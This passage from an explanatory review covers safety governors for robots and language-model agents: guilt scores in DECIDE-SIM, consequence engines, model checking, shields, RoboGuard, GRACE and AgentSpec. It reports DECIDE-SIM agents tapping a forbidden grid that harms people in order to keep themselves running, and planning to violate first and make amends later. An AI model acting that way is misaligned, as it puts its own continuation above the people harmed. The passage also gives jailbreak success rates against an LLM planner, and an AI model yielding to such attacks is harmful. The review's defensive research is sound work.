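Regulating each agent separately barely helped, because the danger arose from agents crossing each other's paths. Pairwise norms produced a large improvement, but the filter was built to reduce the same near-collisions that the test counted. Batzorig and colleagues call the results illustrative, and they have not yet compared the method with other safety techniques or tried it on physical robots.

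#### DECIDE-SIM

Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, applied a guilt score to language models, the type of software behind chatbots. In their simulation, DECIDE-SIM, four copies of a model each control an agent that must keep its power supply above zero for 13 turns. The agents can share a battery, give each other power or tap a forbidden grid. They are told that the grid supplies hospitals and homes and that using it harms people. In two of the three settings, the agents start with enough power to survive. In the scarcest setting, all four can still survive without the grid if they divide the battery equally.

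When an agent taps the grid, its guilt score rises to the maximum of 10 and then falls by one each turn. While the score is above a set level, the simulator adds a sentence to the model's input describing strong guilt and an impulse to put things right. The effect lasts about three turns. A separate satisfaction score rises when agents share power or meet.

Mohammadi and Yavari tested 11 models without these scores, then applied the scores to two of the models with the worst results. When resources were scarce, the scores cut the share of turns on which Gemini 2.0 Flash tapped the grid from 69% to 15%. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the rate fell from 60% to 13%. Mohammadi and Yavari describe the Gemini result as a 54% reduction, but the rate fell by 54 percentage points, or 78% of its original value.

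However, much of this improvement may come from telling the models about guilt at all. Mohammadi and Yavari also tried putting similar statements about guilt and connection in the instructions from the start, with no changing score. A third version combined the scores with a written memory of each violation. These are the average numbers of forbidden taps per run, over ten runs each:

| Model and resources | Instructions only | Guilt and satisfaction scores | Scores with memory |
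|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, high | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Gemini, medium | 7.3 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| Gemini, low | 8.5 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Qwen, high | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen, medium | 5.7 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| Qwen, low | 20.8 | 6.9 | 3.9 |

Without memory, the scores clearly beat the plain instructions in only one of the six cases, Qwen with scarce resources. With plentiful resources, the instructions did better for both models. Adding memory gave the lowest count in five cases, which suggests that a lasting record of violations helps more than a score that fades within a few turns.

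Mohammadi and Yavari also report that agents given only the instructions sometimes planned to tap the grid first and make amends later. A guilt score that rises after the act makes this harder to plan but does not prevent the act. Arkin's adaptor removes the weapon, whereas an agent in DECIDE-SIM can tap the grid again on its next turn, however high its score.

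## How do governors for other robots work, and can they be proved correct?

Arkin's governor can always fall back on doing nothing, because a drone that doesn't fire breaks none of the governor's prohibitions. A robot that looks after people often lacks that option. If it stands still while someone walks towards a hole in the ground, the person falls in. Its governor has to evaluate inaction by the same standard as action, and sometimes has to interrupt the robot's task to start a rescue.

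### The consequence engine

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, describe a governor of this kind that they developed at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. They call it a consequence engine, because it simulates the outcome of each possible action before the robot chooses one. It runs alongside the behavioural controller, which can operate without it. One cycle goes like this:

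1. A tracking system reports where the robot and the people around it are, and which way they are heading.
2. The engine lists the actions the robot could take next.
3. It simulates each action in turn, using a model of the robot, the people and the surroundings.
4. It scores the danger to the robot and to each person. In Winfield's example, 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into a hole.
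5. If the people are equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine passes the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it passes only the action or actions least dangerous to the people, and blocks the rest.
6. The controller chooses from the actions that remain.

In this example, the robot and a person are both moving towards a hole:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
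|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, but the person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, but the person falls in |

If only the robot's own safety counted, it would turn left or stand still. The engine blocks both actions and allows only "ahead right", so the robot bumps into the person to keep them out of the hole. Winfield and colleagues claim only that their robot is "minimally ethical", but they compare this behavior with Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction.

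#### One robot and two people to save

The group tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots. Robot A used the engine and had a destination on the other side of a hole, a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. Another e-puck, H, stood in for a person. It drove straight ahead and steered round obstacles, but it could not detect the hole. Every half second, the engine simulated the next ten seconds for each of about 30 possible moves. A laptop ran the simulation because the robot's computer was not powerful enough.

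When A was alone, it avoided the hole every time. When H was heading for the hole, A left its route, cut H off and then continued to its destination. This also worked on every run. The rescue relied on H's obstacle avoidance, which turned H away when A came close. A real person might stop, step around the robot or trip over it.

The group then added another stand-in at the same distance from the hole. In Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), Winfield gives the results of 33 runs:

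| Stand-ins rescued | Runs | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14 | 42% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Both | 3 | 9% |

People often quote this result as 14 failures in 33 trials, a figure that Gizmodo repeated from New Scientist. That is correct if a failure means that A rescued nobody, but at least one stand-in fell into the hole in 30 of the 33 trials. A rescued 22 of the 66 stand-ins.

Nothing in the software corresponds to worry, although New Scientist described the robot as "fretting over its decision". The stand-ins were in equal danger, so nothing in the engine's calculation favoured either. The engine also started afresh every half second and kept no record of which one A was already going to rescue. A tiny difference in position could therefore switch A from one stand-in to the other. Winfield found from the videos that A lost time switching until it could reach neither. In the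 successful runs, small differences in where and when the robots started happened to break the tie.

Frequent restarts also helped, because the engine wrongly assumed that H would travel in a perfectly straight line, and restarting corrected the resulting error as A approached.

Winfield's group considered adding a rule to break ties but decided against it because it thought such a rule should rest on ethics, not engineering. That is a good reason not to program a preference for, say, children over adults, but A only needed to pick one stand-in, at random if necessary, and keep going. Winfield says there was clearly time to rescue one, and few ethicists would object to choosing at random when the alternative is to save nobody.

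### A governor for conversations

Arkin's group later adapted its military design to protect people from each other's behaviour instead of the robot's. Parkinson's disease can cause facial masking, a loss of movement in the face, so a patient who is grateful or amused may look blank. Without the usual non-verbal cues, the relationship between patient and caregiver can deteriorate. In *Ameliorating Patient-Caregiver Stigma in Early-Stage Parkinson's Disease using Robot co-Mediators*, Arkin proposed a robot that monitors the two people for a mismatch in their perceived emotional states.

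In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Shim and Arkin describe a governor meant to protect the dignity of both patient and caregiver. Dennis and Fisher explain that it keeps the basic structure of the military version. One module turns cues such as raised voices into logical statements, and another applies rules to them. These rules select an action for the robot, such as a remark or a gesture, whereas the military rules block actions. The robot does not intervene until a rule applies.

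In an interview with Weng (2017), *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, Arkin said the rules come from occupational-therapy guides instead of the laws of war. They apply when, for example, the patient and caregiver start to yell at each other or one of them starts to leave the room. The governor responds to these serious incidents with a strong correction. A companion component, which grew out of the ethical adaptor, handles milder problems. It models the caregiver's empathy and the patient's shame and embarrassment, and uses subtle non-verbal cues to guide the conversation before it escalates.

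Arkin told Weng that the hard part is recognising when someone's dignity is under threat. A microphone can measure volume, but volume doesn't show whether someone is being humiliated. The rules Arkin mentions could be triggered when nothing is wrong, since a couple may talk loudly because one of them is hard of hearing, and a caregiver may leave the room to answer the door. Neither rule would detect a cruel remark made in a quiet voice.

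To evaluate the governor, the researchers installed it on a humanoid robot and recorded it intervening in simulated situations. According to the project page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, they showed the videos to people aged 60 or older and asked whether the robot's responses were appropriate. (Arkin gave the minimum age as 50 when he described the group's tests to Weng.) The interviews also produced suggestions for improving the rules and the robot's behaviour. IEEE Spectrum's *Robots Could Act as Ethical Mediators Between Patients and Caregivers* mentions "let's calm down" as a less accusatory phrase for the robot, and reports plans to also use physiological data to detect emotions.

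The participants judged other people's arguments on a screen. At the time of the interview with Weng, the group had not yet tested the governor with Parkinson's patients. The study can show what older people consider appropriate, but not whether a patient feels more respected or more embarrassed after a robot interrupts an argument.

### Checking every possible run

Experiments like these cover only the situations somebody thinks to try. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes a humanoid robot's later consequence engine, which assigns a penalty for breaking each of Asimov's three laws. A small change in the code, even a typing error, could reverse the robot's priorities. A few test runs might reveal an error that large, but one that rarely shows up could go undetected through thousands of runs.

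Model checking uses software to work through every state a program can reach and test whether a stated property holds. Suppose a lift's doors must never open between floors. A tester could ride the lift a thousand times and still miss a sequence of button presses that opens them. A model checker tries every sequence, and either confirms the property or finds a run that breaks it. This works only if the number of states is finite and small enough to search, so engineers usually have to simplify their model of the physical world.

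Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the consequence engine in a form that a model checker could examine. Their version ranks people above robots and gives each outcome a severity score. Let harm<sub>h</sub>(a) be the sum of the scores for everything the engine predicts will happen to actors of type h, such as people, if the robot takes action a. From a set of actions A, the engine keeps:

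Best<sub>h</sub>(A) = {a in A : harm<sub>h</sub>(a) ≤ harm<sub>h</sub>(a′) for every a′ in A}

The engine applies this filter for people first, then applies it for robots to the remaining actions. The robot's own safety therefore matters only when several actions are equally good for people. If more than one action remains after both filters, the robot takes the one that brings it closest to its destination.

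Adding up the scores can give odd results. On the scale from Winfield's example, bumping into three people scores 12 and letting one person fall into the hole scores 10, so the engine would let the person fall. Whoever sets the scores has to think about such sums, because a model checker can confirm that the engine follows the scores but not that the scores are right.

Dennis and colleagues checked the filter using four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: a person falls into the hole, the robot falls in, a person has a collision, or the robot has one. The model checker covered all 65,536 cases. Whenever the engine selected an action that it predicted would put a person in the hole, it had predicted the same for every other action. The group proved similar results for other outcomes. The engine never picks an action that it predicts will be worse, under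 its ranking of harms, than another available action.

### A correct choice from false beliefs

In this proof, a belief is a statement stored in the program, such as "person 1 is in danger". The proof covers what the engine does with these statements, whether or not they are true. Suppose workers have dug another hole that is missing from the robot's map. The engine predicts that the only safe action is to steer a person away from the mapped hole, but doing so sends the person into the new one. The person is hurt even though the engine chose its action as the proof guarantees.

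People can also come to harm when the robot's beliefs are true. Dennis and colleagues placed the engine in a simulated five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each of two people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. Model checking confirmed that if the robot believed a person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them, it never came to believe that the person had fallen in. Yet one of the two people had about a 72% chance of falling in.

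Both results are correct, because the robot had no safe path to that person. It always moved first to a far corner, the safe square nearest its destination, which left the hole between it and the person. The engine simulates only one action at a time, so it did not account for the move putting the robot out of reach when someone needed help. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their engine cannot recognise when an action will leave it with only bad options later. We can infer little about real robots from the 72%, which is specific to this crude grid.

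The proof doesn't cover the e-pucks either, because they ran different software, which combined several weighted scores and took the action with the highest total. The proof is still useful because it shows that an engineer can write a consequence engine that follows its priorities without exception. But a robot would have to run the rebuilt version for the proof to apply to it.

Dennis and Fisher propose splitting the work between several "evidential reasoners", which would each establish the facts about one concern, such as safety or privacy, and an "ethical arbiter", which would decide how to act on those facts. Engineers could then prove that the arbiter follows its rules and check separately how accurate each reasoner is.

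### When every option breaks a rule

Dennis, Fisher and other colleagues have also applied model checking to software for unmanned aircraft. Their system, ETHAN, is for exceptional circumstances and assumes that separate testing or proof has covered normal operation. A planner sends it several possible plans, each labelled with the ethical principles it would break. The principles include not colliding with people, not colliding with aircraft, and obeying the Rules of the Air. A policy ranks the violations for the current situation.

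In their work on aircraft, the researchers proved that the agent never carries out a plan it knows to be unethical if it has an ethical one. If every plan breaks a principle, it chooses the least unethical plan under its policy. Here is an invented example, in which an aircraft is losing power and the planner has found three plans:

| Plan (invented) | Principle it would break |
|---|---|
| Land on a crowded sports field | Do not collide with people |
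| Glide to a runway that another aircraft is using | Do not collide with aircraft |
| Turn back through closed airspace | Obey the Rules of the Air |

If the policy ranks hitting people as the worst violation and breaking the Rules of the Air as the mildest, the aircraft turns back. A governor that never allowed any of the three principles to be broken would block every plan, and the aircraft would come down wherever it happened to be.

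The result depends on the quality of the policy and the planner. The agent can't choose to ditch in an empty lake unless the planner generates that plan. If the planner doesn't detect the crowd on the sports field, the plan to land there will have the wrong label, and the agent may choose it even though the proof still holds.

Nallur criticises the aircraft proof for assuming that designers have foreseen the one context in which the agent operates, and that only one plan could apply. He is right that the method is limited to what designers foresee, because no policy can rank a kind of harm that they left out. But his point about a single plan does not fit ETHAN, which is designed to rank competing plans.

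A ranking also can't separate two options that are equally bad. The 2015 consequence engine would break such a tie by distance to the robot's destination, so a robot that could save only one of two people might go to whichever was on its way. That is better than saving neither, but the choice would then be based on navigation, when Winfield's group had wanted to base it on ethics.

### Enforcing written rules on a care robot

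An ethical policy for a care robot has to cover ordinary situations as well as emergencies. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents SLEEC@run.time, a system for enforcing such policies. SLEEC stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural, the kinds of concern its rules cover. Runtime enforcement means checking and correcting a system's behaviour against formal rules while it operates.

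Their example is a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre, which guides patients with diabetes through exercises and a strict diet. It has nine rules. The one for training sessions reads roughly as follows:

- IF the patient is not exercising, THEN show the next exercise after one minute,
- UNLESS the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, IN WHICH CASE encourage them,
- UNLESS the robot has already encouraged them, IN WHICH CASE ask on the screen what they want to do,
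- UNLESS the exercises have caused physical problems, IN WHICH CASE tell the patient that the session is suspended and alert a nurse.

Each clause pairs a condition (C<sub>0</sub> to C<sub>3</sub>) with an obligation (O<sub>0</sub> to O<sub>3</sub>). The software checks the clauses in order and stops at the first false condition. For example, the robot carries out O<sub>1</sub> if C<sub>0</sub> and C<sub>1</sub> are true and C<sub>2</sub> is false.

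This order can lead the robot to continue a session after a patient is injured. Suppose a patient finishes every repetition but pulls a muscle. C<sub>1</sub> is false, so the software never reaches the clause about physical problems, and a minute later the robot shows the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order to avoid interrupting a session when a patient merely lacks motivation, and they say that the robot's ordinary software should deal with severe physical problems.

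The mealtime rule has the same structure, with a more worrying result. Its last clause alerts a nurse if the patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), but the earlier clauses concern patients who are asleep and in the REM stage. As written, the rule gives only a reminder to eat to a patient who is awake, at risk and not yet ready to eat.

#### The enforcement loop

While the robot operates, the system repeats four steps:

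1. The monitor turns sensor readings into conditions. For example, a room at 26°C or above counts as too warm.
2. The enforcer passes the conditions to a rule engine, which works out the robot's obligations.
3. The executor translates the obligations into tasks, such as displaying a message.
4. The robot's own software carries out these tasks ahead of anything it had already planned.

Unlike Arkin's governor, which waits for the controller to propose an action, this loop responds to changes in the situation, so it can require something the controller never proposed, such as calling a nurse. It can also let through an action that no rule mentions, because it does not review each proposal. Developers can use tools to check new rules for contradictions, such as obligations to open and close a door at the same time, and can then load the rules while the robot is running.

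#### The tests and their cost

De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 test cases with random conditions and worked out which obligations should follow from the rules. The system produced the expected result in all 750, which shows that the software follows the rules. But the expected results used the same reading of the clauses as the system, so showing the next exercise to a patient with a pulled muscle would have counted as correct. The researchers also supplied the conditions directly, without using the robot's sensors, so the tests don't show whether the system would recognise a tired or injured patient.

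They measured the delay that enforcement added, with the rules running on a workstation connected to a small robot over Wi-Fi:

| Part of the system | Average delay | 99% of delays were within |
|---|---|---|
| Rule engine alone | 1.68 ms | 8 ms |
| Enforcer, including the rule engine | 43.6 ms | 56 ms |
| Whole enforcement system | 76.1 ms | 93 ms |

A delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters in a robot that reminds people to eat. The rule engine's running time grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses, so doubling the clauses makes it take about four times as long. In a further 5,500 tests on artificial rule sets, the rule engine averaged about 15 ms on a set about the size of a published example with 39 rules. Rule sets would have to become much larger before the delay became a practical problem.

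The group also tested the training rule on ARI, a humanoid robot, which carried out the right obligation in each situation. That prototype could not yet handle time limits, so it could not enforce the one-minute rest. The group has not tested the other eight rules on ARI.

De Sanctis and colleagues count the robot's state as ethically acceptable when no rule requires action, provided that the rules are complete. To check the rules, they interviewed four academics who had published on the SLEEC approach, and revised the rules after each interview. After one revision, the robot asks before keeping the door open when the room is too warm, because the patient may want it closed for privacy. The experts disagreed about whether withholding a patient's data without consent protects the patient's autonomy or simply follows the law. All four work in fields related to computer science, and a nurse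 might have questioned why the hypoglycaemia alert depends on the patient being asleep.

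## Can a governor restrain a system that learns or uses a language model?

Training adjusts a neural network's internal numbers until its outputs are good enough. This produces no list of rules that an engineer could read and correct, and even the developers often cannot explain why the network chose one action over another. A governor is attractive for such a system because it only has to check the action, however the network produced it. Engineers can also retrain or replace the network without rebuilding the governor.

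The difficulty is getting the governor the facts it needs in a form that its rules can test. Arkin's group gave its governor ready-made statements such as "the target is near a cultural landmark". A robot that runs on a language model receives camera images and free text, and it produces plans with many steps, so somebody has to turn all of this into similar statements. Actions need translating too, because a motor command specifies only a movement, while a moral rule applies to what that movement amounts to. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, borrow an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which the same movement counts as moving a finger, pulling a trigger or committing murder.

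### Shielding a system that learns by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives rewards and gradually favours the actions that bring higher rewards. It may have to try a dangerous action to learn that the action is dangerous, which is unacceptable for a robot near people. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed a governor for this setting, called a shield. An engineer supplies a formal safety rule and a simplified model of how the surroundings can change, and software uses them to compute the safe actions for every situation before training begins.

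Suppose a robot on a grid must move one square north, south, east or west at each step, and must never hit a wall or another robot. It has a wall to its north, another robot directly to its south, a dead end one square deep to its east, and open floor to its west.

| Move | What could happen | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| North | The robot hits the wall | No |
| South | The other robot may still be there | No |
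| East | The other robot may block the way out, so that any further move is a crash | No |
| West | The robot has room to keep clear | Yes |

Moving east breaks no rule at the time, but it can lead to a position from which the robot cannot avoid a crash. To find such traps, the software treats the problem as a game against the surroundings. It works out W, the set of states from which the robot can obey the rule indefinitely, whatever the surroundings do within the limits of the model. In state g, after observation l, the shield allows these actions:

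Allowed(g, l) = {a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}

Here δ(g, l, a) is the state that follows if the robot takes action a. In one of the group's examples, software controls the valve of a 100-litre water tank. Once the valve opens, it must stay open for three seconds, and up to two litres a second can flow in. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

Engineers can put the shield before the learner, where it gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. They can also put it after the learner, in the same position as Arkin's governor, where it replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

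In one test, a robot on a nine-by-nine grid had to visit coloured areas in a set order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. Computing the shield took two seconds. Only the learners without a shield received negative scores, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster, partly because they learned about more than one action from each correction. In another test, a simulated car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed.

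The shield has to stay on after training. If it always replaces a dangerous action with a safe one, the learner may never learn to avoid the dangerous action, and its final strategy may still include it. The robot could then carry out that action for the first time if someone switched the shield off.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded system obeys its rule and always has at least one safe action available, provided that its surroundings behave as the model allows. If the engineer in the invented example had assumed that the other robot moves one square at a time, but it could move two, the proof would no longer apply. The model must also stay small enough to compute. On a ten-by-ten grid, a robot and one moving obstacle can occupy 10,000 combinations of squares, and a robot and four moving obstacles can occupy 10 billion.

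The group's experiment with the video game *Seaquest* avoids the translation problem. The learner controlled a submarine and saw only images of the screen. The shield required the submarine's depth, its remaining oxygen and the number of divers it had picked up, which the researchers read directly from the simulator. This method would not work for a hospital robot, which has no simulator to supply the true state of the ward.

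Later work has relaxed some of the original assumptions. Batzorig and colleagues describe shields for several agents that software computes while the agents operate, because shields fixed in advance can be too restrictive. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) deals with rules that contain adjustable values, and cites work on shields for systems that observe only part of their surroundings or observe them late. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) concerns guarantees stated as probabilities, which are useful where no action is certain to be safe. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard mathematical model of decisions with uncertain results.)

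### RoboGuard: turning general rules into specific ones

A language model can plan for a robot in a building that no engineer has modelled in advance, so nobody can compute a complete shield beforehand. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, present RoboGuard, a governor that writes its detailed constraints while the robot operates. It works like this:

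1. Before the robot starts, an engineer writes a few general rules and describes the robot's functions. The main tests used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.
2. The robot's mapping software builds a map of places and objects, including people, and records which places connect.
3. A language model separate from the planner reads the rules and the map, and works out step by step what each rule forbids in this building. It never receives the user's instructions.
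4. This model writes the results as constraints in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually".
5. Ordinary software combines the constraints, converts them into a state machine and runs the proposed plan through it.

Suppose the map shows a construction area at region 7. The model might generate G(!goto(region_7)), where G means "always" and ! means "not". A plan to visit region 2 and then region 7 would fail at its second step. Constraints can also cover the order of events. For example, a constraint can keep the robot from blocking a doorway by requiring it to move away later whenever it goes there.

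Ravichandran and colleagues say the last stage follows the original plan as closely as safety allows, but their published algorithm is cruder. It returns the plan if the plan satisfies the constraints, and otherwise returns only the constraints. These specify what the robot must avoid but not how it could complete the harmless part of its task, so a person or the planner still has to come up with another plan.

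#### Results

The researchers tested RoboGuard with a planner based on GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, in simulations of real indoor and outdoor sites. They wrote 70 harmful instructions and tried each in three settings. Most trials included attacks meant to manipulate the language model into producing plans it would normally refuse.

| Simulated test | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
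| Unsafe plans after a plain harmful instruction | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Unsafe plans after an attack prepared without access to RoboGuard | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Unsafe plans after an attack with full access to RoboGuard | Not applicable | 5.2% |
| Safe tasks completed | 100% | 100% |

The planner already refused almost every plain harmful instruction, so RoboGuard added little there. It helped mainly by continuing to work when the planner's own safeguards had failed. The perfect score on safe tasks is weak evidence that RoboGuard rarely blocks useful work, because each site had only ten of these tasks, and they were requests such as counting the chairs or finding a place to sit.

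The group also installed the system on a wheeled robot. In tests with 35 harmful instructions, all the attacks produced unsafe plans without RoboGuard, and none did with it. In one trial, the planner was told to drive into a person who was not yet on the map. RoboGuard let the robot explore, and once the mapping software had found the person, RoboGuard added a constraint that kept the robot away. Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the better results on the physical robot to easier scenes, since they could make the simulated ones harder.

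An engineer can change RoboGuard's rules to suit the job. For a simulated rescue robot, its developers dropped the privacy rule, because the robot had to look for victims, and added a rule against obstructing emergency workers. Under the new rules, attacks produced unsafe plans in 97.5% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.5% with it. The change also altered what counted as unsafe, so a plan to film an injured person would break the original rules but not the new ones.

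### GRACE: separating moral reasoning from goals

RoboGuard's constraints are absolute, so it has no way to weigh a patient's privacy against their safety. GRACE, the design that Jahn and colleagues propose, represents such considerations as reasons that other reasons can outweigh. It divides the decision between three modules:

- The Moral Module interprets the situation and works out which types of action are permissible, such as "report a risk of harm".
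- The Decision-Making Module contains the original AI system. It chooses the specific action that best serves its goal within those types.
- The Guard checks whether the chosen action really belongs to a permissible type, and blocks it if not.

In symbols, with o for the current observation and Φ for the set of permissible action types:

Φ = MoralModule(o)

a<sub>proposed</sub> = DecisionModule(Φ, o)

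a<sub>final</sub> = Guard(a<sub>proposed</sub>, Φ, o)

Unlike the controller in Arkin's prototype, the decision module receives the limits before it makes a proposal. The Guard then provides a second check, because a neural network may not stay within the limits.

The Moral Module uses a logic that the philosopher John Horty developed. Each rule links a fact to an action that the fact supports, and a ranking settles some conflicts between rules. A person or committee called the Moral Advisor can correct the rules by naming a wrong action, what the system should have done, and the reason.

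Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical therapy assistant that starts with two rules. It must protect private data and follow a patient's explicit wishes, with the patient's wishes taking priority. A patient writes that they are going to a park and intend to harm themselves there. The patient's location is private and the message contains no explicit wish, so only the privacy rule applies. Calling for help would reveal the location, so the assistant does nothing.

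The Moral Advisor sees this and objects that the assistant should have reported the foreseeable danger. The Moral Module adds a rule to report such dangers and ranks it above the privacy rule, the only rule that had applied. Next time, the assistant can call for help, and the Guard checks details such as whether the number the assistant proposes to dial belongs to an emergency service.

If a patient in the same situation also asks the assistant not to intervene, the duty to report conflicts with the duty to follow the patient's wishes. The new rule is not ranked against the second duty, so the Moral Module permits either course and the decision module chooses. This undermines the reason for separating the modules, because the most difficult moral question in the example is left to the part of the system that pursues goals and whose reasoning nobody can inspect. A safer design would send unresolved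 conflicts to a person and protect the patient's life by default if nobody answers in time.

The example also shows that GRACE learns a missing rule only after the system has behaved badly and somebody has noticed. Jahn and colleagues mention two proof-of-concept implementations and plan to test reliability, but they report no measurements. They argue convincingly that people could find and dispute a bad rule, but they give no evidence that GRACE makes a system safer.

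### AgentSpec: rules for software agents

AgentSpec, by contrast, has measured results. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small programming language for rules that govern agents, systems in which a language model carries out tasks with software tools or a robot. AgentSpec intercepts the agent before it acts, after it observes a result and when it finishes. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement step, as in these two examples:

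| Part of the rule | Money transfer | Pouring |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent is about to transfer money | The robot is about to pour a liquid |
| Check | The recipient is not a verified family member | The object below is not on a list of things that may get wet |
| Enforcement | Ask the user to confirm | Stop |

A rule can make the system stop, ask the user, run a prepared action, or prompt the language model to reconsider. Developers write each check as a short piece of ordinary code, so they can inspect and test it separately from the model.

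On a set of household tasks for a robot, the rules eliminated every hazardous outcome that the researchers measured:

| Type of task | Carried out without AgentSpec | Carried out with AgentSpec |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous: breaking or dropping things | 78.57% | 0% |
| Hazardous: property damage | 68.75% | 0% |
| Hazardous: fire | 28.57% | 0% |
| Safe | 58.62% | 54.26% |

The agent completed about 7% fewer of the safe tasks than before, a modest drop given that it already failed at four in ten. But Wang and colleagues wrote the rules by hand from detailed descriptions of the risks in the test. The zeros show that the language can express suitable rules and that the software enforces them, but not how many hazards the rules would miss in a home the developers had never considered.

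The group also gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions, and the agent tried to run code in 422 cases. AgentSpec flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The paper's claim of more than 90% holds only if two categories are excluded in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the expected flaw, which leaves 333 out of 364. The researchers inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 harmless and let them run. If AgentSpec had stopped everything it flagged, about one stop in six would have been unnecessary.

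### When the facts are wrong

All these systems can apply a rule perfectly and still fail because their facts are wrong, as in the proofs about rule-based robots. A theorem guarantees that RoboGuard's final stage always respects the constraints it receives, so Ravichandran and colleagues accept that failures come from the stage that writes those constraints. In some trials, for example, the language model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool.

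They measured how much this stage matters by changing it and repeating the attacks in a simulated office building:

| How the language model wrote the constraints | Unsafe plans |
|---|---|
| With step-by-step reasoning | 4.3% |
| Without step-by-step reasoning | 12.8% |
| Without reasoning, and with more randomness in its output | 25.7% |

The final check was the same each time, so the increase came entirely from worse constraints. GPT-4o also produced the plans and the constraints, so a gap in its knowledge could affect both. Newer models may make fewer such errors, but even a perfect model would need an accurate map.

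Language models also make mistakes when they write permanent rules. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules, which stopped 87.26% of the risky code and 95.56% of the hazardous household tasks, and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. Some rules were too narrow. One protected only the system files named in the examples, and another set a speed limit for fog or rain that applied only in the fast lane. Another rule was too broad. It was meant to stop liquids from being poured when the result would be unsafe, but it banned all pouring, even to water a houseplant. The paper uses the terms precision and recall inconsistently, so it is unclear how many safe tasks these rules blocked.

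A governor's response to an unfamiliar case depends on how the developer writes the check. The handwritten pouring rule permits only listed objects, so the robot stops needlessly if the list omits a new kind of plant pot. RoboGuard permits whatever its constraints do not forbid, so the robot can still access a hazard that RoboGuard does not recognise. The instructions to RoboGuard's language model include the phrase "do not be too conservative". That phrase influences how much risk the robot takes, but measuring the effect requires testing.

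The same problem arises with care robots. De Sanctis and colleagues require that software be able to evaluate every condition in their rules as true or false. Their robot scenario includes a smartwatch that reports heart rate and glucose trends. A glucose limit is easy to write as a condition, but "the user has physical issues resulting from the exercises" is much harder, because a fast pulse could mean illness or a good workout.

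### Harm from steps that are each allowed

A plan can be dangerous even if no single step looks dangerous. In one of AgentSpec's test tasks, a robot finds a mug, fills it with water, picks it up, finds a laptop and pours the water on it. The first four steps are harmless, and an AgentSpec rule stops the fifth. The rule works because that step is recognisably harmful by itself.

Suppose a robot moves boxes one at a time into a corridor. No box blocks the way on its own, but the twentieth leaves too little room for a stretcher. The robot will stop in time if its software measures the remaining gap and applies a rule that checks whether the next box will block the corridor. If the rule checks only whether each box is safe to lift, it would permit all 20.

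A shield can judge an action by what could follow it, which is why the water-tank shield blocks the valve early. Batzorig and colleagues argue that existing safeguards mostly judge actions one at a time and so miss harm that builds up. This is too broad for shields, and in their own comparison they credit shielding with evaluating a whole course of action. A shield still covers only the harms that its rule describes and its model can predict, and it may not predict what other agents will do.

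RoboGuard can check the order of steps within a plan. But its published algorithm starts each check from the same initial state, so the robot's actions under earlier plans affect the check only if they appear on the map. A user could ask every hour where a colleague is. Each answer might be acceptable, but together they would form a record of the colleague's movements that no single plan contains. The rule about moving away from a doorway also has a gap, because "eventually" sets no time limit.

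AgentSpec's formal definition gives each check access to the whole history of the task, so a developer could write a rule about accumulated harm, but the published examples test only the current action or situation. To write such a rule, the developer would have to decide how much history to keep and how much harm to allow.

### Delay

A governor can give the right answer too late. The systems differ mainly in when they do the difficult work:

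| System | Work before the robot operates | Work at each check |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | Computing the safe actions, which took two seconds or less in the 2017 tests | Looking up the current state |
| AgentSpec | Writing the rules | 1.11 ms on average for the household robot, 2.83 ms for the programming agent |
| RoboGuard | Writing general rules | One request to a language model, using about 4,330 tokens |

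AgentSpec takes a few milliseconds to test a rule's conditions, which is negligible compared with the agents' average running times of 9.82 and 25.4 seconds. If the rule then requires a person to approve the action or a language model to reconsider it, the total delay also depends on how quickly the person or model responds.

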